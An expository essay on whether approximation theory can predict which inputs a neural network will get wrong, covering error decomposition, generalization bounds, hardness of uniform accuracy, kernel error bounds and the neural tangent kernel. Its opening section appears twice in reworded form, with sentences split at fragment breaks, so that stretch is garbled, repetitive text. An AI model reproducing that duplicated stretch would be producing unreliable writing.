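# Can approximation theory predict where neural networks will generalize badly?

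## The question and the terms it needs

Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can stand in for more complicated ones. Its older subjects are polynomials, splines and wavelets. Since the 1980s it has also covered neural networks, the adjustable functions behind image classifiers, weather models and chatbots. A network that does well on average still gets some inputs wrong, and the people who rely on it would like to know in advance which ones. The question is whether approximation theory, alone or together with statistical and optimization theory, can predict them.

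### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Layers of such units feed into one another until the last layer produces an output. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, set out the rest of the procedure. Someone collects a sample of m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), say photographs of handwritten digits together with the digits they show. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output of the network Φ lies from the right answer. Training changes the parameters step by step, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss over the sample:

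(1/m) Σ ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is gradient descent. Its stochastic version uses a small batch of examples at each step.

What matters afterwards is performance on digits outside the sample. To say anything about that, Petersen and Zech assume that the sample and all new inputs come independently from a single data distribution. The generalization error is then the average error of the trained network on new inputs drawn from that distribution. (Petersen and Zech call this average the risk, and use "generalization error" for its excess over the average loss on the sample.)

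Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and training can reduce the error on those examples to zero. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any noise. It constrains very little of what the network does elsewhere. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks still fit the training images perfectly, but their error on new images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 90%, the same as random guessing.

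Networks can fit correctly labelled training data and still generalize badly, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) shows. Its base network has 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the possible networks are finite in number but far too many to list. The researchers used a random walk from statistical physics to estimate how many of them reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 600 training digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, a typical network that fitted all 600 classified 75.0% of new digits correctly. Gradient descent on the same 600 digits reached 88.5%. With only 30 training digits, the figures were 28.5% and 58.7%. More data narrows the set of functions that fit, and the training procedure has a large influence on which of them is learned. These networks are small and have unusual weights, so I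 would not expect the same percentages from a large model, but many functions can fit the same training data whatever the network's size.

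## The question and the terms it needs

Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely simple functions can match more complicated ones. It began with subjects such as polynomials, splines and wavelets, and since the 1980s it has also covered neural networks, the adjustable functions behind image classifiers, weather models and chatbots. A network that does well on average still gets some inputs wrong, and the people who rely on it would like to know which ones in advance. The question is whether approximation theory, alone or together with the theories of statistics and optimization, can identify those inputs.

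### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Layers of such units feed into one another until the last layer produces an output. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, set out the rest of the procedure. Someone collects a sample of m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), say photographs of handwritten digits together with the digits they show. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output of the network Φ lies from the right answer. Training changes the parameters step by step, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss over the sample:

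(1/m) Σ ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is gradient descent. Its stochastic version uses a small batch of examples at each step.

What matters afterwards is performance on digits outside the sample. To say anything about that, Petersen and Zech assume that the sample and all new inputs come independently from a single data distribution. The generalization error is then the average error of the trained network on new inputs drawn from that distribution. (Petersen and Zech call this average the risk, and use "generalization error" for its excess over the average loss on the sample.)

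Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and training can bring their error on those examples down to zero. Fitting every training example exactly, including the noise, is called interpolation, and it puts little constraint on what the network does elsewhere. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of training images with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks still fit the training examples perfectly. Their error on new images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 90%, the same as random guessing.

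Networks that fit their training data can differ in how well they generalize even when the labels are correct, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) shows. Its base network has 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, though far too large to list them all. The paper uses a random walk from statistical physics to estimate how many of them reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 600 training digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a typical network that fitted all 600 classified 75.0% of new digits correctly, while gradient descent on the same number of digits reached 88.5%. With only 30 training digits, the figures were 28.5% and 58.7%. More data therefore narrows the choice among functions, and the training procedure has a substantial effect on which of the remaining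 functions the network learns. The percentages may not carry over to large models with ordinary weights, but the ambiguity about which function a network will learn does not depend on size.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes this choosing as a soft inductive bias, meaning a very flexible family of functions combined with a preference for the simpler ones among those that fit. Some bias is unavoidable because no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data. This result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) invokes. Any forecast of where a network will fail is therefore a claim about how well the bias of the training procedure matches the target function, which is the true relation between inputs and outputs that the network is meant to learn.

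### Three sources of error

A network can go wrong because no setting of its parameters is good enough, because the sample is misleading, or because training stops at a poor setting. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, turn these into exact quantities. Take a family of networks. Write R(φ) for the average loss of a network φ over the whole data distribution, R̂(φ) for its average loss on the sample, and R* for the lowest value of R that any function at all could reach. (R* need not be zero, since some scrawls could be a four or a nine.)

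- The approximation error is the lowest R(φ) in the family, minus R*. It measures what the networks could represent.
- The estimation error, which Jiao and colleagues call statistical error, is the largest gap between R(φ) and R̂(φ) for any network in the family. It measures how badly the sample can mislead.
- The optimization error is R̂ for the trained network, minus the lowest R̂ in the family. It measures what training failed to find.

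Adding them up takes three steps. Pick any comparison network φ in the family. The trained network's R exceeds its own R̂ by at most the estimation error. Its R̂ exceeds R̂(φ) by at most the optimization error. And R̂(φ) exceeds R(φ) by at most the estimation error again. Chain these together, choose the best φ available, and the result is

R(trained) − R* ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimization error.

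Each term in this inequality is one number for the whole distribution and does not depend on a particular input x, so knowing all three exactly would not show where a network makes mistakes. Small terms guarantee a low average error, but because the inequality is only an upper bound, the error can also be low when the terms are large. This matters in practice because a family of networks that can fit random labels includes some that match the sample and fail everywhere else. Those networks make the estimation error about as large as it can be, even when the network that training finds works well. Petersen and Zech therefore treat the classical estimates as void when there are more parameters than examples.

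Approximation theory in the strict sense covers only the first item on the list. The survey *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) mostly assumes full access to the target function. DeVore and colleagues warn that a function may be easy to approximate with unlimited access and still be impossible to approximate from the information available. The best-known result in the field, universal approximation, is that for any continuous target on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network comes within that tolerance. They find this a weak explanation of why networks succeed, because polynomials, splines and wavelets have the same property.

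In approximation results, the mathematician picks the parameters by hand, as Welper (2024) points out in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, so it remains unclear what a network can provably achieve when an ordinary training method picks them. For example, we might prove that some network reads every handwritten eight correctly without knowing whether 600 examples are enough to single out that network or whether gradient descent would find it. Predicting a trained network's mistakes requires all three kinds of theory. Jiao and colleagues review recent analyses that treat all three at once, though for a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and a constrained form of gradient descent.

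### The average, the group and the single input

Suppose a digit classifier misreads 2% of new images. Forecasting that error rate is an aggregate prediction. Forecasting that the errors will fall on eights that look like nines is a group prediction, because it concerns the error on a describable set of inputs. Forecasting that the classifier will misread image 417 is an input-level prediction.

We can calculate the coarser levels from the finest one by counting, but not the reverse. An error rate of 2% on 10,000 test images means 200 mistakes, which could be distributed among the images in more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways. Some theorems instead bound the uniform error, which is the largest error over all inputs in a region. Such a bound applies to every image in the region, so it gives no reason to single out image 417.

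*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that systems with the same average performance can fail in different conditions, and that some systems' failures are easier to predict than others'. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%, and plots where each one succeeds according to how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. A simple formula predicts success quite well for one system using only windingness, and for another using only fogginess. For two more, the formula needs both features. The last two systems' failures are so scattered that any pattern, if there is one, would need a much more complicated formula.

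A group prediction cannot be used directly if the group is defined by the correct label. For example, to place an image among the "eights that look like nines", one must already know that it is an eight. The prediction becomes usable only when someone restates it in terms of visible features, such as "images whose lower loop is small or not quite closed". Some of those images will be nines that the classifier classifies correctly, so the restated prediction is weaker than the original.

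Simon and colleagues see an emerging "mechanics" of learning, modelled on physics, that mainly describes coarse statistics of training and in which accurate average-case predictions matter more than worst-case bounds. This is a sensible ambition for a young science, but achieving it would still leave largely open where networks make errors.

### Kernels, in a picture

Several of the theories that come closest to predicting where errors occur use kernels. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. In a kernel method, that number determines how much fitting the data at one input affects the prediction at the other.

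For example, a ring road 100 km long might have thermometers at a dozen places, and the task is to estimate the temperature everywhere else. One possible kernel is a bell curve in the distance between two places, with a standard deviation of 5 km. Two places 1 km apart score 98% of the maximum, and two places 20 km apart score almost nothing. A reading therefore changes the estimate a lot nearby and hardly at all on the far side of the ring.

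Now take any pattern of temperatures around the ring, and replace the value at each place with an average of the values everywhere, weighted by similarity. Most patterns come out with a different shape. Certain patterns keep their shape and only shrink. These are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and the factor by which each one shrinks is its eigenvalue. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, writes the condition as

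∫ K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) dx′ = λᵢ φᵢ(x),

where K is the kernel, φᵢ an eigenfunction and λᵢ its eigenvalue. On the ring road the eigenfunctions are plain waves. A wave with one crest around the whole ring keeps 95% of its height, and a wave with ten crests keeps less than 1%. Any reasonable temperature pattern is a sum of such waves.

The kernel norm measures how complicated a function is relative to a given kernel. If the function is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients cᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, its squared norm is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ. One unit of the single-crest wave adds about 1.05 to this sum, and one unit of the ten-crest wave adds about 139. Kernel regression, in its plain form, selects the function with the smallest norm among those that pass exactly through the readings. Wilson uses a similar penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, on the coefficients wⱼ of a polynomial. This penalizes high powers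 of x more heavily, so the fit is a straight line whenever the data lie on one.

These ideas are relevant to neural networks because very wide networks, under suitable conditions, learn as kernel regression does, with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. The thermometer example also shows what a kernel can help predict. Suppose a shaded gorge at kilometre 63 makes 2 km of the ring road much colder than the rest, and there is no thermometer in it. The fitted curve will pass smoothly over the gorge. From the kernel and the thermometer positions, we can predict that the curve will miss narrow features between thermometers, but not that its estimate at kilometre 63 will be too warm, because the position of the gorge is a fact about the target function.

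### Four tests of a usable prediction

A forecast of a network's failures is useful in practice if someone makes it before seeing the labels and without knowing the true answers, and if it holds for networks as people actually train them and beats simple methods.

The timing condition rules out explanations made after the event, since almost any error seems understandable in hindsight. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination, and asks whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. The condition applies only to the labels of the inputs being forecast, so a prediction may use the training labels.

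Requiring a forecast to work without the true answers is stricter than the timing condition. Simon's theory, for example, meets the timing condition because it predicts expected performance from an architecture, a target function and a number of training examples, without training a network. But it needs the target function, and anyone who already had that would have little use for the network. General assumptions can sometimes replace the true answers. If there is good reason to think the target has a small kernel norm, for example, then deep, narrow dips between training points are unlikely, and the estimates there deserve some trust. How far the forecast can go then depends on how well one can justify the assumption.

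Theories often fail on networks trained in practice because the cases simple enough to analyze are idealized. One such case is a network with hand-picked parameters. Another is the linearized network, which replaces the real one with a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters. Simon and colleagues say it predicts accurately in its own setting, but often overestimates how many examples ordinary networks need because it leaves out the new internal features they develop during training.

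The simple method to compare a theory against depends on the level of prediction. For average error, that method is to set aside some labelled examples and count the network's mistakes on them. With 10,000 examples, the estimate for the 98% classifier has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. A theory is unlikely to improve on that for an existing network whose future inputs will be similar to those examples. A theory of average error is more useful before training, or when the inputs are about to change.

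For single inputs, the weakest rival is a forecaster that knows only the average and gives every image a 98% chance of success. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting the errors of language models, uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect forecaster scores 0. Repeating "98%" scores 0.0196, which is close to perfect even though the forecast gives no information about which images will fail. The paper therefore also reports a rescaled score, in which a perfect forecaster gets 1, the repeated average gets 0, and anything worse than the average is negative. Stronger rivals are what the paper calls assessors, predictors that learn from a record of a model's past successes and failures. The benchmark's baseline assessors predict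 from the question alone, before the language model has processed it, and use no theory of how the model learned.

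## What theorems guarantee on average and at every input

### A good network exists

The universal approximation theorem, mentioned earlier, guarantees accuracy at every input at once. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that one hidden layer is enough, with any continuous activation function (the nonlinear function inside each unit) other than a polynomial. For every continuous target f on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance ε > 0, some such network Φ satisfies

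|f(x) − Φ(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of units needed. Andrew Barron proved a theorem, also in 1993, that does so for targets that are not too jagged. He measured the jaggedness of a target f by C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω, where |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave of frequency ω in f, so rapid oscillations count for more. If C is finite, then for every n, some network with n sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n over a ball of radius r. This bound covers only the average error. Doubling the number of units halves it in any number of dimensions, although C itself can be enormous when there are many.

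In both theorems, the good network depends on all of f, but training uses only the values of f at the sample points. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) constructed a small example in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* where this difference matters. Each input is a pair of numbers, and only the first affects the correct label. The first number ranges from about 0.74 to 1. This range is divided into seven intervals, and the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 from one interval to the next. The networks have one hidden layer of 104 ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Thesing and colleagues prove that some network of this size labels every input correctly, except perhaps within 0.01 of a boundary between intervals, and that its training loss can be made arbitrarily small.

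Then they trained four networks of this size. Two of them, one trained on 7 examples and the other on 5,000, saw data in which the second number was 0.0001 when the label was 1 and 0 when the label was 0. Both learned to rely on the second number. They were right wherever this cue was present and answered 0 everywhere once it was removed. The other two networks trained with the second number fixed at 0. The one trained on 10,000 examples learned the intervals, but the one trained on 5,000 did not. The existence proof is the same for all four networks, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will go wrong.

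### Bounds on the average error

Generalization bounds do apply to the network that training returns. They limit the gap between its average loss on new inputs and its average loss on the training sample, and most of them look roughly like this:

test loss − training loss ≤ C √((D + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The theories differ mainly in the complexity D. In the oldest, D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can label in every possible way. All networks of one architecture therefore have the same D. Norm bounds calculate D from the sizes of the trained weights. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior, a probability distribution over networks fixed before looking at the data. D is large if training ends in a region where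 the prior has little probability.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, sharpen the PAC-Bayes approach. They give each trained network f its own complexity, log(1/π), where π is the total prior probability of the networks that behave almost like f. If π is one in a million, the complexity is about 14. The "points" in the title are trained networks, not inputs. The inequality bounds a difference of two averages, so no choice of complexity measure can make the bound depend on the input x. PAC-Bayes, VC and norm bounds of this form all give one number per network for the same reason.

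That number is usually far too large even as a forecast of the average. Li and Xu's widest network for MNIST has 115 million parameters, and its error rate on new digits exceeded its training error by 2.1 percentage points. They put its complexity at 48 million, less than 1/400 of the corresponding VC figure. But the standard MNIST training set has 60,000 images, and √(48,000,000/60,000) is about 28. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out no possible error rate unless the constant C is tiny.

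The complexity is more useful for comparing networks. Across six image classifiers of increasing depth, trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million while the measured gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The VC figure rose about fortyfold across the same six networks. The ordering by complexity is imperfect, since the second-shallowest network had a higher complexity than the shallowest but a smaller gap. These results are some evidence that the complexity can predict which networks will generalize worse on average over inputs.

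### Why accuracy everywhere costs so much more

A network can have a low average error and still make large errors on some inputs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 values of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), at uniformly distributed points. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as large. An average of 0.0028 implies that errors above 0.1 occur on at most 2.8% of inputs, but it doesn't determine which inputs those are. Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter had studied this pattern systematically in experiments published in 2021, and the target function is based on one of theirs.

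Berner and colleagues then ask how many samples anyone would need to rule such errors out. The unknown target takes d numbers between 0 and 1 as input. The learner knows that it is a ReLU network with L layers, at most 3d units per layer and no weight larger than c. The learner may query the exact value of the target at m points, choosing each point in the light of the earlier answers, and may use any algorithm at all, with unlimited computing time. The requirement is that the uniform error be at most ε for every target of this kind. Their theorem is that

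m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · ε^(−d), with Ω = c^L (3d)^(L−1) / 48.

For ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to m ≥ (2 c^L (3d)^(L−2))^d. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the expression in brackets is about 47 billion, so m must be at least about 10¹⁶⁰. The network to be recovered has only about 11,000 parameters.

The proof uses the fact that a few ReLU units can produce a bump, a function that is zero everywhere except on a tiny cube, where it rises to a peak. If the input space is divided into more such cubes than there are samples, at least one cube contains no sample. If the target is the bump on that cube, every query returns zero, just as it would if the target were zero everywhere. The algorithm must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half the height of the bump. Choosing each query point based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all zero.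 Choosing the points at random does not help much either, because the space can be divided into enough cubes that any given set of samples misses at least half of them.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how high a narrow bump can rise. The limit on the weights also limits the steepness, so a bump half as wide can be only half as high. With m samples in d dimensions, the empty cube has a width of order m^(−1/d), and the unavoidable error shrinks at the same rate. In 15 dimensions, halving the error takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many samples. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that shrinks at this rate, using an algorithm that only copies values from nearby samples, but the constants in the two bounds differ greatly.

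A narrow bump barely affects the average error because it occupies almost none of the input space. For root-mean-square accuracy, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

In an earlier theorem from 2021, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved the same kind of obstacle for functions that networks approximate efficiently, but only in the limit of very many samples, so the theorem gave no concrete numbers. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes the general situation, in which networks with n parameters can approximate certain classes of functions with an error of order n^(−α), for a large α, but no method that works from N samples comes close to the corresponding rate in N.

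To test whether ordinary training runs into these bumps, Berner and colleagues ran 8,640 experiments in which they trained one network on samples of another, with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout. In a one-input case with 100 samples, it was 0.0027, against an average of 0.00024, because narrow spikes in the target fell between the samples. These errors are small in absolute terms, and the experiments used far fewer dimensions than those in which the theorem has a large effect.

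Berner and colleagues state most of the theorem's limits themselves. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that each algorithm has at least one bad target but leaves open whether typical targets are bad. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the target beyond the architecture and the size of the weights. A learner who knew that the target was a polynomial in one variable of degree below m could recover it exactly from m samples, and one who knew that a polynomial came close could fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network. Knowing more about the target can therefore get around the bound, but more computing cannot. The theorem is hard to use for predicting failures because the bump could be in any of the empty cubes, and in 15 dimensions nearly all the cubes are empty.

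The third limit is the ReLU activation. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) replaces it with the smooth activation tanh and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. For tanh networks with P parameters, almost any choice of 2P + 1 sample points is enough to bound the error everywhere. If two such networks differ by at most η at those points, they differ by at most η/κ at every input in the region, for some constant κ > 0. For the architecture above, 2P + 1 is 22,233.

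The two results are compatible because a tanh network cannot be exactly zero on one region and nonzero on another. A bump anywhere changes the output at least slightly in every open patch of the input space, so exact measurements could in principle detect it, but the change may be extremely small. The theorem allows all 22,233 points to lie in one tiny corner of the region, which suggests how small κ can be. If κ were 10⁻²⁰, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place could become an error of 10,000 elsewhere. The theorem also requires the parameters to stay within a bounded set away from degenerate networks, such as those with two identical units, and κ depends on that set. In earlier work on tanh networks with rounded measurements, Grohs and Trödler found that the obstacle returns for sample sizes up to a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth. I would therefore not read the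 new theorem as a practical way around the old one, because it moves the difficulty from the number of samples to their precision.

### A bound that varies with the input

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) derives an error bound for kernel methods on noise-free data, with a separate value at each input x. Let f be a target with finite kernel norm ‖f‖, and let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through the data at x₁, …, xₙ. Let K be the table of similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between data points, and let k(X, x) be the column of similarities between the data points and a new input x. The derivation takes four steps.

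1. The kernel norm comes from an inner product. If f and g have coefficients cᵢ and bᵢ in the eigenfunctions φᵢ, then ⟨f, g⟩ = Σ cᵢbᵢ/λᵢ. The function k(·, x) has coefficients λᵢφᵢ(x), so the eigenvalues cancel and ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = Σ cᵢφᵢ(x) = f(x).
2. The fit is a weighted sum of the observed values, s(x) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ), with weights w = K⁻¹k(X, x). Rewriting each value of f as in step 1 gives f(x) − s(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)⟩.
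3. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Hence |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) ‖f‖, where P(x) is the norm of k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ).
4. Multiplying out the square of that norm gives P(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

The kernel k(x, y) = min(x, y) on the interval from 0 to 1 is simple enough to work through by hand. Every function with finite norm satisfies f(0) = 0, its squared norm is the integral of f′(t)², and s joins the data points with straight lines. Suppose there are data at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The point 0 adds no information because f(0) is always 0, so K includes only the other three.

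At x = 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1, the weights are 0, ½ and ½, and the similarities to the data points are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. So P² = 0.6 − (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2, and P is about 0.45. At x = 0.15 the same calculation gives P² = 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025, and P is about 0.16. The bound is nearly three times as large in the wide gap as in the narrow one.

How the actual errors compare depends on the target. The three targets below each have a kernel norm of exactly 1, so they share the same bound.

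| Target | Error at 0.15 | Error at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The straight line f(x) = x | 0 | 0 |
| Zero, except for a triangular peak between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Zero, except for a triangular peak between 0.2 and 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Upper bound, P(x)‖f‖ | 0.16 | 0.45 |

For the two peaks, the error reaches the bound, so no better bound is possible from P and ‖f‖ alone. But for the straight line, the bound is positive where the error is zero, and for the narrow peak, the error occurs at the input with the lower bound. The formula for P(x) doesn't include the labels, so it ranks inputs only by how wrong the fit could be, given the gaps in the data.

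The training labels can affect the bound through its constant. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a sharper version in which the multiplier is √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²), where ‖f‖ and ‖s‖ are the norms of the target and the fit. This multiplier is zero for the straight line. It is the same at every input, so it does not change how the bound ranks inputs. Calculating it also requires ‖f‖, which cannot be determined from the data.

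P(x) also has a statistical interpretation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by the kernel. If a Gaussian process with mean zero is conditioned on the data, its mean at x is exactly s(x) and its standard deviation at x is exactly P(x). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* proves that the typical error over random functions equals the worst error over functions of norm 1. Some uncertainty scores used in practice derive from this quantity. The statistical interpretation has the same weakness as the bound. Unless f is a typical draw from the process, a nominal 95% interval need not contain f(x) 95% of the time, which is why statisticians normally use the observed labels to tune the kernel first.

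P(x) is the closest this section has come to a usable forecast for individual inputs. Calculating it doesn't require the label at x. But it is defined for kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so it applies to a neural network only to the extent that the network behaves like that kind of regression.

### Errors where the data are dense

Error can also be large where the data has no gaps. In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) trained a network with 16 hidden units on 1,000 noisy observations of the Doppler function, a standard test curve that oscillates rapidly near 0 and slowly further away. Its slope reaches about 190 below x = 0.15 and stays under about 10 above x = 0.5. The network fitted well over most of the range, but below about x = 0.2 it smoothed the oscillations away. The observations were spread uniformly over the interval, so a kernel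 that depends only on distance would give those inputs about the same P(x) as the rest.

Banerjee and Sarkar point out that the existing guarantees for networks trained on all the data concern the error integrated over all inputs, and leave open what happens at one particular x where the target is rough. They obtain a guarantee at a single x by changing the method. For each new input, they train a fresh network on the k nearest training examples only. The error of this local network f̂ then satisfies

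|f̂(x) − f(x)|² ≤ 2T + 2A²R^(2α).

T is the mean squared difference between f̂ and the true function at the k neighbours, and R is the distance to the farthest of them. The error can change by at most A·r^α over a distance r, where A and α are constants, so the error at x exceeds the error at any neighbour by at most A·R^α. Squaring this bound and averaging over the neighbours gives the inequality.

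A larger k reduces one part of T by averaging out more noise, but it also increases R and makes the neighbourhood harder to fit. The best compromise depends on how rough the target is near x, which nobody knows in advance. Banerjee and Sarkar use the labels to choose k, which gives their rule information about the target that P(x) lacks. The rule takes the largest neighbourhood whose estimate agrees with those from all smaller ones, within a margin calculated from the noise level and the size of the network. Where the target oscillates quickly, estimates from wide and narrow neighbourhoods should soon disagree, so the rule settles on a narrow one.

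Even without that rule, local training helped on the Doppler function. With k fixed at 5, the median of the mean squared error over 50 simulated data sets was 0.003, compared with 0.023 for the network trained on all the data. But local training requires a new round of training for every input. The inequality is also hard to use for numerical forecasts because T involves the true function, and A and α describe that function's unknown roughness. It applies only to the locally trained networks, not to the single network that smoothed over the oscillations.

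## Spectral bias and the neural tangent kernel

The bound P(x)‖f‖ requires a fixed kernel. A neural network trained by gradient descent has a kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) identified in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that it stays fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide. The kernel's eigenvalues determine which parts of a target function such a network learns early, and so what kind of error remains when training stops.

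### From gradient descent to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ at input x, and let θ₀ be the starting parameters. The derivation has four steps.

1. Near θ₀, the output is roughly linear in the parameters: f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀). The vector g(x) is the gradient at θ₀. It lists how much the output at x changes per small change in each parameter.
2. Let rⱼ = f(xⱼ; θ) − yⱼ be the error on training example j, and let the loss be ½ Σ rⱼ². Gradient descent with very small steps moves the parameters at the rate dθ/dt = −Σ rⱼ g(xⱼ).
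3. The output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, therefore changes at the rate df(x)/dt = g(x) · dθ/dt = −Σ K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.
4. For the training inputs themselves, step 3 becomes dr/dt = −Kr, where r is the list of errors and K is the table of similarities between training inputs. Split r into eigenvectors of that table. Each component c then changes independently of the others, at the rate dc/dt = −λc, so c(t) = c(0) e^(−λt).

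With enough training examples, these eigenvectors closely approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions. The error along each eigenfunction therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Share of the error left at time 10 | Time until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 460 |

Two inputs have a high similarity if changing the same parameters raises the output at both. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a simple case, where the inputs lie on a circle and the ReLU network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, which is the only layer trained. Inputs separated by an angle δ have similarity (1 + cos δ)(π − δ)/4π. This is 0.5 for an input and itself, 0.125 for inputs a quarter turn apart, and 0 for opposite inputs.

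If the network's output starts close to zero everywhere, solving the equation in step 3 gives its output at any input at any time:

f(x) at time t = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) y,

where y is the list of training labels and I is the identity matrix. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves k(x, X) K⁻¹ y, the kernel regression fit s(x) from the previous section. The bound P(x)‖f‖ then applies, with P and the norm calculated from the NTK. A network whose starting output is random and not close to zero keeps an extra random term. Jacot and colleagues show that this term is zero at the training inputs, but elsewhere it differs from one training run to the next.

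The formula uses only the inputs and the training labels, so it can predict the network's output at x before training. Calculating the error at x also requires the true answer there.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

Step 3 holds for a network of any width if the gradients are computed at the current parameters. The approximation keeps using the gradients from the start of training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide under the standard scaling, in which the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width. Each weight then moves so little that the gradients stay the same, but there are so many weights that the output still changes substantially. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

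Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on 512 MNIST digits. The kernel's first eigenfunction was almost constant, with an eigenvalue of 0.0457, and the second had an eigenvalue of 0.00108. A wide network should therefore correct an error in its average output about 42 times as fast as an error along the second eigenfunction. The researchers chose a target that differed from the network's starting output only along the second eigenfunction. In theory, the error should keep its shape and shrink as e^(−0.00108t). Wider networks matched this prediction more closely. Networks of width 100 deviated more and converged faster, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

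Proofs for finite networks require enormous widths. Basri and colleagues prove that deep networks follow the exponential formula if their width is at least of order n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples, which gives 10²⁴ for ten examples. In practice, much smaller networks can behave this way. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that the outputs of networks of practical size closely matched those of their linearized versions across several architectures and loss functions.

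Width alone does not put a network in the lazy regime, however. If the last layer's weights start smaller, in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, the weights must move further to fit the data, and the network enters the feature-learning regime, where its internal representations change even at infinite width. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions that the three units used.

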